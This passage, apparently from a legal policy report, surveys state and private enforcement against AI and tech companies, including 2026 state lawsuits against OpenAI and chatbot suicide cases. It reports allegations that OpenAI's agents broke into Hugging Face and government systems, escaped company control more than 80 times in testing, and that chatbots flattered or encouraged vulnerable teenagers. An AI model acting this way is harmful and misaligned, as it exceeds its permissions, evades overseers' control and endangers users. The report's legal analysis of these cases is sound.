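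The FTC had a respectable argument for setting aside the Rytr order. A writing tool has many honest uses, and the commission's dissenters had argued in 2024 that this made Rytr a poor target for a theory meant for companies that supply others with deceptive material, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Ferguson's position had not changed, which suggests he was not doing the company a favour. The consequences go beyond Rytr, though. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a product unfair, and such evidence usually emerges after the product has been on sale for some time.

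The CFPB did the same thing on a larger scale. In 2025 it ended, changed or promised not to enforce 22 orders, and Halperin said it had never terminated a settlement before. Navy Federal Credit Union, which serves military families, had agreed in 2024 to refund more than $80 million in overdraft fees. The bureau ended that order in July 2025 and cancelled any refunds not yet paid. Bureau officials argued that customers had seen the fee disclosures and opted in to overdraft coverage, and that the bureau had punished Navy Federal for conduct that predated its guidance.

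Court orders held up better, though not always. Townstone, a small Chicago mortgage lender, settled a discrimination case in November 2024, and a judge entered the settlement as a final judgment with a $105,000 penalty. The following March, the CFPB and Townstone jointly asked the court to cancel the judgment so that the bureau could return the money. The judge refused, reasoning that a settlement has to be final at some point.

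However, judges do not look for violations of their orders. In January 2025, a federal court barred another lender, Draper & Kramer, from the home mortgage business for five years. That May, the CFPB told the company it would stop monitoring compliance and take no steps to enforce the order, according to Consumer Federation of America and Protect Borrowers' *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2025). The ban is still a court order, but the only party likely to complain about a breach has said it won't. The bureau also got court orders against two other lenders, Trident and Trustmark, ended early. Ending the remaining duties is a smaller step for a judge than cancelling a judgment and refunding the penalty, which may be why those requests succeeded and the Townstone one failed.

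The Capital One settlement avoids this weakness. The *Stipulation and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) allows each of eight states, including Ohio under a Republican attorney general, to ask the court to enforce the terms. The order would go unenforced only if all eight states stopped pursuing it.

### Illinois lets people sue and Texas does not

Illinois and Texas passed similar laws on fingerprints and face scans but assigned enforcement differently. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) requires companies to tell people what they are collecting and get their written consent, and anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. Texas's law (2009) also requires notice and consent, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

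| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Sums at stake | $1,000 per negligent violation, $5,000 per reckless or intentional one | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Years before the first major case | About 7 (2015) | 13 (2022) |
| Number of cases | Well over a thousand | Two major ones |
| Largest results | Facebook, $650 million | Meta, $1.4 billion; Google, $1.375 billion |
| Who got the money | The people affected and their lawyers | The state |

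The Facebook cases come close to a controlled comparison because both concerned the same feature, which suggested names for faces in users' photos. Illinois users sued in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. About 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. Texas sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent, in February 2022, three months after the company announced that it was shutting the feature down. Each settlement cost Meta around $50 per state resident, but Texas sued seven years later, and the private plaintiffs' work in Illinois must have made its case easier to plan.

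Google's 2025 settlement with Texas covered claims about location tracking and private browsing as well as biometrics, so nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the money was for the biometric claims.

A law that nobody has enforced can still affect a cautious company. When Google released an app feature in 2018 that matched users' selfies with famous paintings, it withheld the feature in Illinois and Texas, four years before Texas filed its first case. Smaller companies, with fewer lawyers, probably paid less attention to the Texas law.

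Private suits in Illinois have also changed how an AI company does business. Clearview AI built a face-recognition service from billions of photos it copied from the internet. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Illinois law in 2020, without needing a federal agency to act, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide.

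The reach of the Illinois law also exposed companies to damages far out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company violates the law each time it scans someone without consent, not just the first time. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its workers scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use company computers. It estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion. That is almost $1.8 million per worker, or about 360 scans each at $5,000 a scan. A worker could be scanned that many times in a year or two without suffering any harm beyond a missing consent form.

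The Illinois legislature responded to the court's decision in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind. Under that limit, 9,500 workers could collect at most $47.5 million ($5,000 each) if White Castle had acted recklessly or intentionally, and $9.5 million ($1,000 each) if it had been negligent. The company settled that year for about $9.4 million, so $17 billion was never a realistic amount for it to pay, but it was a powerful threat that employers used to persuade legislators. Changes in federal priorities since 2008 have not weakened the Illinois law, but the state weakened it in response to one court decision that went too far.

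### Why states seldom enforce HIPAA

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996, gives patients no right to sue. In 2009 Congress let state attorneys general enforce it in federal court. Connecticut brought the first case in January 2010, against the insurer Health Net over a lost disk drive, and settled for $250,000. States first filed a joint HIPAA lawsuit in late 2018, when a group led by Indiana sued a medical software company over a data breach. Sixteen states shared $900,000, or about $56,000 each. States have used the power somewhat more since then, but it remains a minor part of their enforcement work.

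One reason is money. A state can collect only $100 per violation of HIPAA, up to $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. Under its own law, Texas can seek up to $25,000 for a single fingerprint. Breach cases need technical experts and may take years, so a state that relied on HIPAA alone would often spend more on a case than it recovered, even if it won. A state must also notify the federal health department before suing, if it can, and must wait if the department already has its own case.

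Low penalties cannot be the whole explanation, because states also made only modest use of a power that carries far larger ones. The statute that created the CFPB lets states enforce its ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. In *State Enforcement As A Federal Legislative Tool*, Chopra and Frotman (2025) counted about 50 state actions under that statute, compared with about 350 by the CFPB through January 2024. They call this record a success, although both were senior CFPB officials with an interest in saying so.

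The better explanation is that attorneys general usually have a state law that is sufficient. Covington's *Even as states step up, they can't fully fill CFPB's shoes* (2025) lists state statutes and the federal grant of power as the two ways states can fill the CFPB's gap. In the Zelle case, New York relied on state law alone and then fought to return the case to state court. Relying on state law also kept the CFPB out of the case. A state that sues under the federal statute generally has to notify the bureau, which may join the case, and the Trump administration has tried to narrow states' power to bring such suits, according to News From The States.

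If Congress lets state attorneys general enforce a federal AI law, most of them will probably enforce it as rarely as they have enforced HIPAA unless the penalties exceed the cost of a technical case. A federal agency's right to intervene in these cases would be harmless while the agency and the states want the same thing, but it would let a hostile administration take part in them.

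## State attorneys general

States rarely use a federal statute like HIPAA when their own consumer law is enough, and their attorneys general took the same approach to AI in 2026. By mid-November, ten states had sued OpenAI and 42 had joined a single subpoena to the company. They relied mostly on statutes and court-made doctrines that long predate chatbots.

### How a case runs

A case usually begins with consumer complaints, a news story or a whistleblower. The attorney general's lawyers then send the company a civil investigative demand or a subpoena, which most UDAP laws let them do before they sue. The company can ask a judge to narrow the request. Private plaintiffs normally see a company's internal records only after their lawsuit has survived a motion to dismiss.

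When many states want the same records, one attorney general usually serves a single subpoena for all of them and shares the results. States have worked this way for decades, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney. New York's Letitia James served OpenAI on June 12 for a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). She asked for records on topics including advertising and how the company keeps people using its products. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had protections in place (Fortune, 2026).

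An attorney general who finds enough evidence can sue, normally in state court. To win a deception claim, the state has to show that the company said or hid something likely to mislead a reasonable customer. The state usually doesn't have to find a customer who lost money, so it avoids most of the standing problems that private plaintiffs face. The judge can order refunds, a penalty for each violation, and an injunction requiring the company to do something or stop doing it.

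Most cases settle, and states have already resolved a few AI cases this way. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarized patient records and advertised an extremely low error rate. Texas's attorney general challenged the figure, and in 2024 the company agreed to explain how it measured accuracy. It denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. In 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that its AI underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also agreed to test its models for unequal results. Massachusetts used existing law to get from Earnest much of what Colorado tried to require of every company through a new law.

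### No AI statute and no federal permission

Florida's suit against OpenAI best illustrates what an attorney general can do without an AI law. Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican, filed it on June 1 in Highlands County and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four under the state's UDAP law and the rest under general doctrines such as negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Its central allegation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing that it could encourage self-harm and give dangerous or false answers.

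EPIC says the suit underlines its long-standing point that no law exempts AI. Attorneys general have likewise applied licensing law to products that pose as doctors or lawyers. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) cites a law firm's analysis that treats Pennsylvania's action against the chatbot company Character.AI as the landmark example.

A state can sue under its own law without federal approval. The company can still try to move the case to federal court, where a judge may combine it with similar cases far away. To guard against this, Uthmeier's lawyers disclaimed every federal claim in the complaint and cited COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, only to show that OpenAI's data collection was unfair under Florida law.

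OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway, arguing that it raised federal questions, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court sent it back in September, about two months later. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that citing a federal law inside a state claim did not give the court jurisdiction, and that "complete preemption" did not apply. This rare doctrine treats a state claim as federal from the start because Congress has taken over the whole subject. Ordinary preemption is only a defence, so OpenAI can still raise it in state court.

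Florida had learned this from an earlier case. In 2023 Uthmeier's predecessor sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram in a Florida federal court, partly under COPPA. A federal judge in Oakland who was handling similar cases from around the country kept most of the suit there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* (2024).

Once a case is in state court, the Justice Department can file its views, argue that federal law overrides the claim, or sue the state separately, but it cannot dismiss the case. A state law against unfair and deceptive practices (UDAP) is also harder to challenge than Colorado's original AI Act because it applies to every business. The FTC's proposed policy statement would not help the department much against a state suit over false safety claims, because the suit would seek to make the company tell the truth,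 which the FTC Act also requires.

### The suits against OpenAI

Florida escalated its case on September 28, when Attorney General Uthmeier asked the court to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing new AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). He cited the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's systems broke into outside servers and government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). He argued that the company cannot regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

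No ruling was known as of early December. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* that Uthmeier has broad standing under the state's consumer laws. That standing lets him sue, but an order against developing models looks much harder to win than one about minors in Florida. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the broader order would affect users in every state. The patchwork argument is strongest here, because a judge in one rural county would be deciding what a national company may build.

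CBS also reported in its October 1 broadcast that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it was confident of better safeguards. The pause can't be credited much to Florida, since the incidents alone gave the company enough reason to stop. It is also voluntary, so OpenAI can end it at any time.

Other states acted in response to the Hugging Face break-in. In August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition complained that a model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight and had broken into several networks.

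Then on October 14, the day the FTC sent its own demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They coordinated the suits but kept them separate so that local juries could hear them, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy profession's trade association. All eight allege that OpenAI marketed its products as safe while rushing its safety tests and letting minors come to harm. They want civil penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could halt advanced testing until the company adopts particular safeguards.

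Zweifel-Keegan uses Arizona's claims as a guide to the rest:

- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings.
- It hid design features, such as flattery and humanlike behaviour, that foster dependence.
- It sold an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
- It offered medical, legal and accounting advice that was unlicensed and often wrong.
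- It failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

Other states added claims under their own laws. Arkansas brought claims for negligence, public nuisance and violations of its children's privacy statute. Montana used its privacy law, which restricts the use, without consent, of design features that keep minors online longer. Iowa stressed harm to older people because its law allows heavier penalties for it.

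California sued last and made the narrowest case. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, filed on November 16 in San Francisco. In the press release *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring.

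California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December.

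| Date in 2026 | States | Action against OpenAI | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | Suit with ten state-law counts | In state court after a federal detour, with no known ruling on the ban Florida wants |
| June 12 | 42, led by New York | Subpoena on user safety, advertising and engagement | No joint suit announced |
| August | 15, led by Iowa | Demand for answers about Hugging Face | Iowa sued separately in October |
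| October 14 | Eight | Separate UDAP suits | Early stages, with no known rulings |
| November 16 | California | Suit for unfair competition and public nuisance | Newly filed |

A deception theory fits the claims about teenagers well, because parents read OpenAI's assurances and relied on them. It fits the hacking incidents less well, because Hugging Face was the victim of an attack, not a customer misled by advertising. The states can argue that users would want to know if OpenAI had lost control of its systems, but they will have to show that this mattered to people choosing a chatbot.

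A public nuisance claim avoids the problem. A nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, and the state can ask a court to order the responsible company to remove the danger. But courts disagree about what nuisance law covers. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it concluded that the law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's courts let a group of cities and counties use it against makers of lead paint, who settled in 2019 for $305 million, 19 years after the case began. Bonta's case is easier in one way, because it concerns what OpenAI itself did in its tests and not what customers did with a product.

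### Why it matters that most of them are Republicans

Eight of the ten attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, and the other two, from Arizona and California, are Democrats. All 15 in Iowa's coalition were also Republicans, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The White House therefore cannot easily dismiss state enforcement as the work of its opponents.

Republican involvement may also protect the states' cases from federal challenge. The Justice Department's case over Colorado's AI Act and its four climate suits were all against states with Democratic attorneys general. Suing Florida or Iowa for protecting children from a chatbot would split the president's party. Republican attorneys general would have even less reason to hold back if a later Democratic administration turned hostile.

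This protection has two weaknesses. First, Republican officials may give in to pressure from Washington, as some Republican legislators did when the White House objected to their bills, and an attorney general can abandon a case more quietly than a legislature can kill a bill. Second, the protection depends on the subject. Republican attorneys general have concentrated on children, dishonest marketing and cybersecurity. Cases about unequal results, like the Massachusetts one against Earnest, are the ones the administration objects to most, and they depend mostly on Democrats.

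The parties also differ on preemption. On September 24, the attorneys general of 26 states and territories sent a letter urging Congress to regulate AI immediately. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, no preemption of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce federal protections, according to the summary in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Oklahoma was the only state on the list with a Republican attorney general, though the group called itself bipartisan. Of the nine states that had sued OpenAI by mid-October, only Arizona signed.

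The others don't necessarily want preemption. The letter also asked for international cooperation to slow AI development, which some Republicans would reject on its own. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general had opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Neither party has that many attorneys general, so the opposition was bipartisan.

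### State AI laws that attorneys general enforce

Some states have also passed AI laws that give the attorney general sole or primary power to enforce them. The most important are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Texas act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
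| Covers | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Large developers of the most capable models | Almost anyone who develops or uses AI in Texas |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Do not build or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime |
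| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $12,000 per curable violation, $200,000 per incurable one, $40,000 a day if it continues |
| Time to fix a violation | None | None | 60 days |

The Texas law is much weaker than its penalties suggest because it gives companies a cure period, or time to fix a violation. The attorney general must notify a company 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time and confirms it in writing. Supporters say this gets problems fixed without a lawsuit, but it also lets a company wait for a notice before complying, at least if nobody has suffered harm that the company cannot undo. The law also offers a defence to companies that follow a recognized risk-management standard.

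New York's penalties are small for the companies concerned, although Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) notes that they reach the millions for repeat violations. Florida's complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so a $3 million fine would be negligible.

Old consumer laws can carry far larger penalties because the penalty applies to each violation. Suppose a landlord's AI tool unlawfully rejects 1,000 applicants in Colorado, where the consumer law allows up to $20,000 per violation. If each rejection counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $20 million. If the judge treats the choice of the tool as one violation, the maximum is $20,000. The two sides will therefore contest the number of violations as hard as the facts of the case.

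Maximum penalties can reach billions of dollars for a chatbot with a large audience. Florida's law allows $10,000 per willful violation, and the state says ChatGPT has millions of users there. One violation for each of a million users would bring the maximum to $10 billion. Judges normally set penalties far below the maximum, taking account of the harm and what the company can pay, but a company still has to negotiate with the maximum in mind.

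The AI statutes are more useful for the information they produce. A state can compare a company's conduct with its published safety framework, much as it would with a discharge permit in a pollution case. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and lets them sue if the company retaliates. But most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a developer may not have to report an AI system that breaks into another company's servers and physically hurts nobody.

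That may be why Bonta did not lead with SB 53, the best-known state law on frontier AI. The cover of the California complaint cites only the state's unfair competition law and its nuisance statute, which are both much older. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part.

These newer laws are also the ones Congress is most likely to override. The FRONTIER Act would block much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The suits against OpenAI could continue because they rest on laws of general application, but there would be less public information to support them.

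### What earlier multistate cases won

States have long experience of joint cases against technology companies, but the cases took very different amounts of time.

| Company | What prompted the case | Settlement | Time taken | What the states got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | In November 2017 it disclosed a data breach that it had hidden for a year | September 2018 | 10 months | $148 million and new security duties |
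| Google | A 2018 report that it stored people's locations after they turned off a setting | November 2022 | About 4 years | $391.5 million and clearer disclosures |
| Meta | 2021 reports that it knew Instagram harmed some teenagers | August 2026 | About 5 years | Up to $17.1 billion and design changes |

The Meta case is the closest model for the suits over teenagers and ChatGPT. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, and others sued in their own courts. Meta settled a week into the trial in Oakland, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The company agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours, age checks and stronger parental controls.

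News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories in the deal. Texas settled separately, bringing the total to about $18 billion, according to *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) from AEI, a conservative think tank. Uthmeier called the deal a "weak payoff attempt", according to Eastman's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (2026). The multistate deal is worth about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue and around 1 percent of the $1.4 trillion that Meta had said the penalties might reach, a figure legal experts thought implausible.

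Whatever one thinks of the settlement amount, the case is strong evidence that state enforcement can survive a change of president. A bipartisan group led the investigation, and the states sued under Biden and won their settlement under Trump.

Five years is too long for AI, though, because companies replace their models so often. The hacking cases could go faster because, as in Uber's case, the company has already admitted the basic facts. California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Only injunctions before trial, like the one Florida wants, are fast enough to keep up with the industry, and judges grant them only if the state shows that it will probably win.

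### Evidence, staff and outside firms

Even a large office has trouble finding out what happened inside an AI company. Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI answered their subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, California went to court partly so that a judge could order OpenAI to hand over more. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the eight states that sued in October also drew on a limited shared set of evidence, mainly chat logs and whistleblower accounts.

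The California complaint names eight staff lawyers, and few other states could assign that many to one case. Attorneys general also need people who can read training logs and test a model themselves, or they have to accept the company's account of what went wrong. They can pay outside experts to do some of this work.

Many states cover the cost by hiring private law firms. Keller Postman, a plaintiffs' firm, signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own lawyers. The firm representing Kentucky in its suit against Character.AI had a leading role in the opioid and social media cases, according to Bloomberg Government. Such firms often pay the expenses and take a share of whatever the state recovers. This lets a small office sue a very large company without asking its legislature for money, and a hostile federal administration cannot cut off the funding.

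But a law firm paid a share of the settlement money earns nothing extra from a safety audit, so it has some reason to prefer a larger payment to stricter duties, even though the public needs the duties more. The attorney general has the final say on a settlement, and some states, including Florida, limit these fees by law. States that want a company to change how it tests its models will still have to insist on it.

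### Elections and changes of mind

State attorneys general don't answer to the president, but most of them are elected. Eight of the ten states suing OpenAI elected an attorney general on November 3. Uthmeier asked for the ban on new models five weeks before the vote, and the group of eight sued less than three weeks before it. The timing suggests that some of the enthusiasm came from the campaign, though it doesn't make the claims false. The slower stages of the litigation will test whether that enthusiasm lasts.

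California Attorney General Rob Bonta's record shows how much one official's position can change. In September 2025 he was "encouraged" after talks with OpenAI's Sam Altman about children's safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He then helped clear OpenAI's restructuring. Because OpenAI began as a charity and attorneys general supervise charities, he could ask for something in return. He obtained a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item that cites Politico. Within about a year he was investigating the company, and then he sued it.

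He became tougher as the evidence got worse, which is how the system should work, but a successor could just as easily relent. Separate suits in ten states offer some protection because a new attorney general in Arizona cannot drop Iowa's case. However, the ten courts may interpret their states' statutes differently, and a win in one state does not bind the others.

### Local courts and the companies' defences

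Attorneys general like local courts because jurors there may sympathize with local families, and companies try to avoid those courts for the same reason. When Florida sued Snap over young people's accounts, Snap made the unusual argument that the case belonged in federal court because the company had acted as a federal officer when it ran anti-smoking campaigns for the Food and Drug Administration. The judge agreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*. AI companies with federal contracts, or with agreements to show the government their models early, may well try the same argument, but it would succeed only if the state's claim related to the federal work.

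The judge also ruled that Florida's limits on minors' accounts violated young people's First Amendment right to free speech. But in November 2025 an appeals court lifted a similar order the judge had issued in a related case, allowing Florida to enforce its law during the appeal, according to NetChoice, the industry group that brought that case.

OpenAI has already raised a First Amendment defence in a private suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. The gunman had used ChatGPT, and Uthmeier's prosecutors are also investigating the company over the attack, according to the Florida Attorney General. The defence is weakest against marketing claims, because the Constitution does not protect false advertising. It is stronger if a state wants a judge to control what a chatbot may tell adults. Most of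 the states have made both kinds of claim, so a judge may well dismiss the claims about what chatbots say and keep those about marketing.

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. In 2024, Meta used it to get some of the states' claims about the design of its platforms dismissed, but the states' main deception claims survived. OpenAI would have a harder time using this defense, since ChatGPT writes its own answers. The company could reply that the answers only rework users' prompts and other people's text, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question. A claim that OpenAI lied about its own safety tests does not depend on that question, because OpenAI made those statements itself.

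## Private lawsuits

A California family sued OpenAI nine months before Florida did. Private plaintiffs do not need an official's approval to sue, and a change of government does not make them drop a case. But they need a legal ground, a lawyer willing to cover the costs, and usually an injury that has already happened.

### Two kinds of claim

A *common-law claim* rests on rules that state judges have made case by case, so it doesn't depend on a statute. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone gets hurt as a result. It can also be liable for selling a product with a defective design, or for failing to warn users of a danger. *Potential challenges to state AI laws* (2025), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, points out that most chatbot suits rely on such long-standing theories and not on new AI statutes.

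A private right of action exists only where a legislature grants it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, bans racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, such as schools. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private people can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. That left only federal agencies to enforce the rules against unintentional disparities. When the Justice Department repealed its version of those rules in December 2025, private plaintiffs could not take over enforcement.

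Common-law claims are harder for federal officials to block than private rights of action created by statute. Negligence law, like UDAP laws, applies to every business, so it doesn't give federal officials a single target as Colorado's AI Act did. Federal AI bills also tend to spare laws of general application, as the FRONTIER Act would. A private right of action in a state AI statute is more exposed because it disappears if a court strikes down the statute or the legislature repeals it. A private right of action in a federal statute is weaker still. The Justice Department already argues that it can end citizen suits under the Clean Air Act whenever it likes.

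Congress can abolish common-law claims, and it has done so for other industries. In 2005 it barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns. The same year it let the health secretary shield the makers of emergency drugs and vaccines from nearly all lawsuits by issuing a declaration.

An AI statute could block private lawsuits less openly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that had burst inside him. He lost because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device and federal law barred states from adding their own requirements. If Congress let an agency approve AI models and included the same bar on state requirements, approval by lenient officials could block injury suits against the developer.

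### What an injured person has to prove

The plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that the product was defective or the company careless, that the defect or carelessness caused the injury, and that the law recognizes the damage.

Duty is fairly easy to show when the injured person was the user, but harder when the user attacked someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Plaintiffs can point to *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient has threatened. But a therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI would have to pick out the real threats from conversations with hundreds of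 millions of people.

The dispute over defects begins with whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs do not suit product liability, Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. If the companies win this point, plaintiffs can still sue for negligence but lose the claims that don't require proof of carelessness. If plaintiffs win it in California and show that a design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). This helps plaintiffs in AI cases because the company holds the test results.

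Causation is probably the hardest part. Judges have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others aren't legally responsible, although there are exceptions. People who die by suicide have often had several troubles at once. Chatbot cases have better evidence than most because the software keeps a transcript. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He says ChatGPT convinced the boy that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Transcripts can prove what the chatbot wrote, but a jury would still have to decide what might have happened without it.

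Damage is seldom disputed in lawsuits over a death, but it is in those alleging addiction or delusions. A federal judge dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to a character modelled on a *Game of Thrones* heroine. She also sued the company's two founders, as well as Google and its parent, Alphabet.

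The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, they argued that courts had consistently thrown out claims against media companies over harmful speech, even when a minor had died, and that users have a right to receive speech.

On May 20, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She also kept Google in the case as a possible maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and that its staff had raised concerns about it in 2021.

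In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman (2025) calls the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. Goldman's first main objection is that words strung together are speech by definition, which seems right, although the Constitution does not protect all speech. The second is that nobody can separate an app's design from its expression, because any discussion of a defect turns into a discussion of what the app does.

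The second objection is weaker because a judge can decide whether an app should have checked ages without reading the chats. Goldman also argues that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. But five weeks after the Garcia ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites.

No higher court reviewed Conway's decision, since defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes. The parties told the court on January 7, 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Garcia permanently dropped the case on October 15 as part of a global settlement that covered other families, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court dockets on an app maker's website. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier.

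### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They claim defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and a violation of California's unfair competition law, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

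The family's best allegation is about design: that OpenAI documented the themes of Adam's conversations and could have stopped them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint adds that OpenAI uses this kind of technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. A jury could follow that comparison without an expert. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards, in breach of OpenAI's terms.

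That month two legal groups filed seven more suits in California. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). Four of the seven people in the suits had died by suicide.

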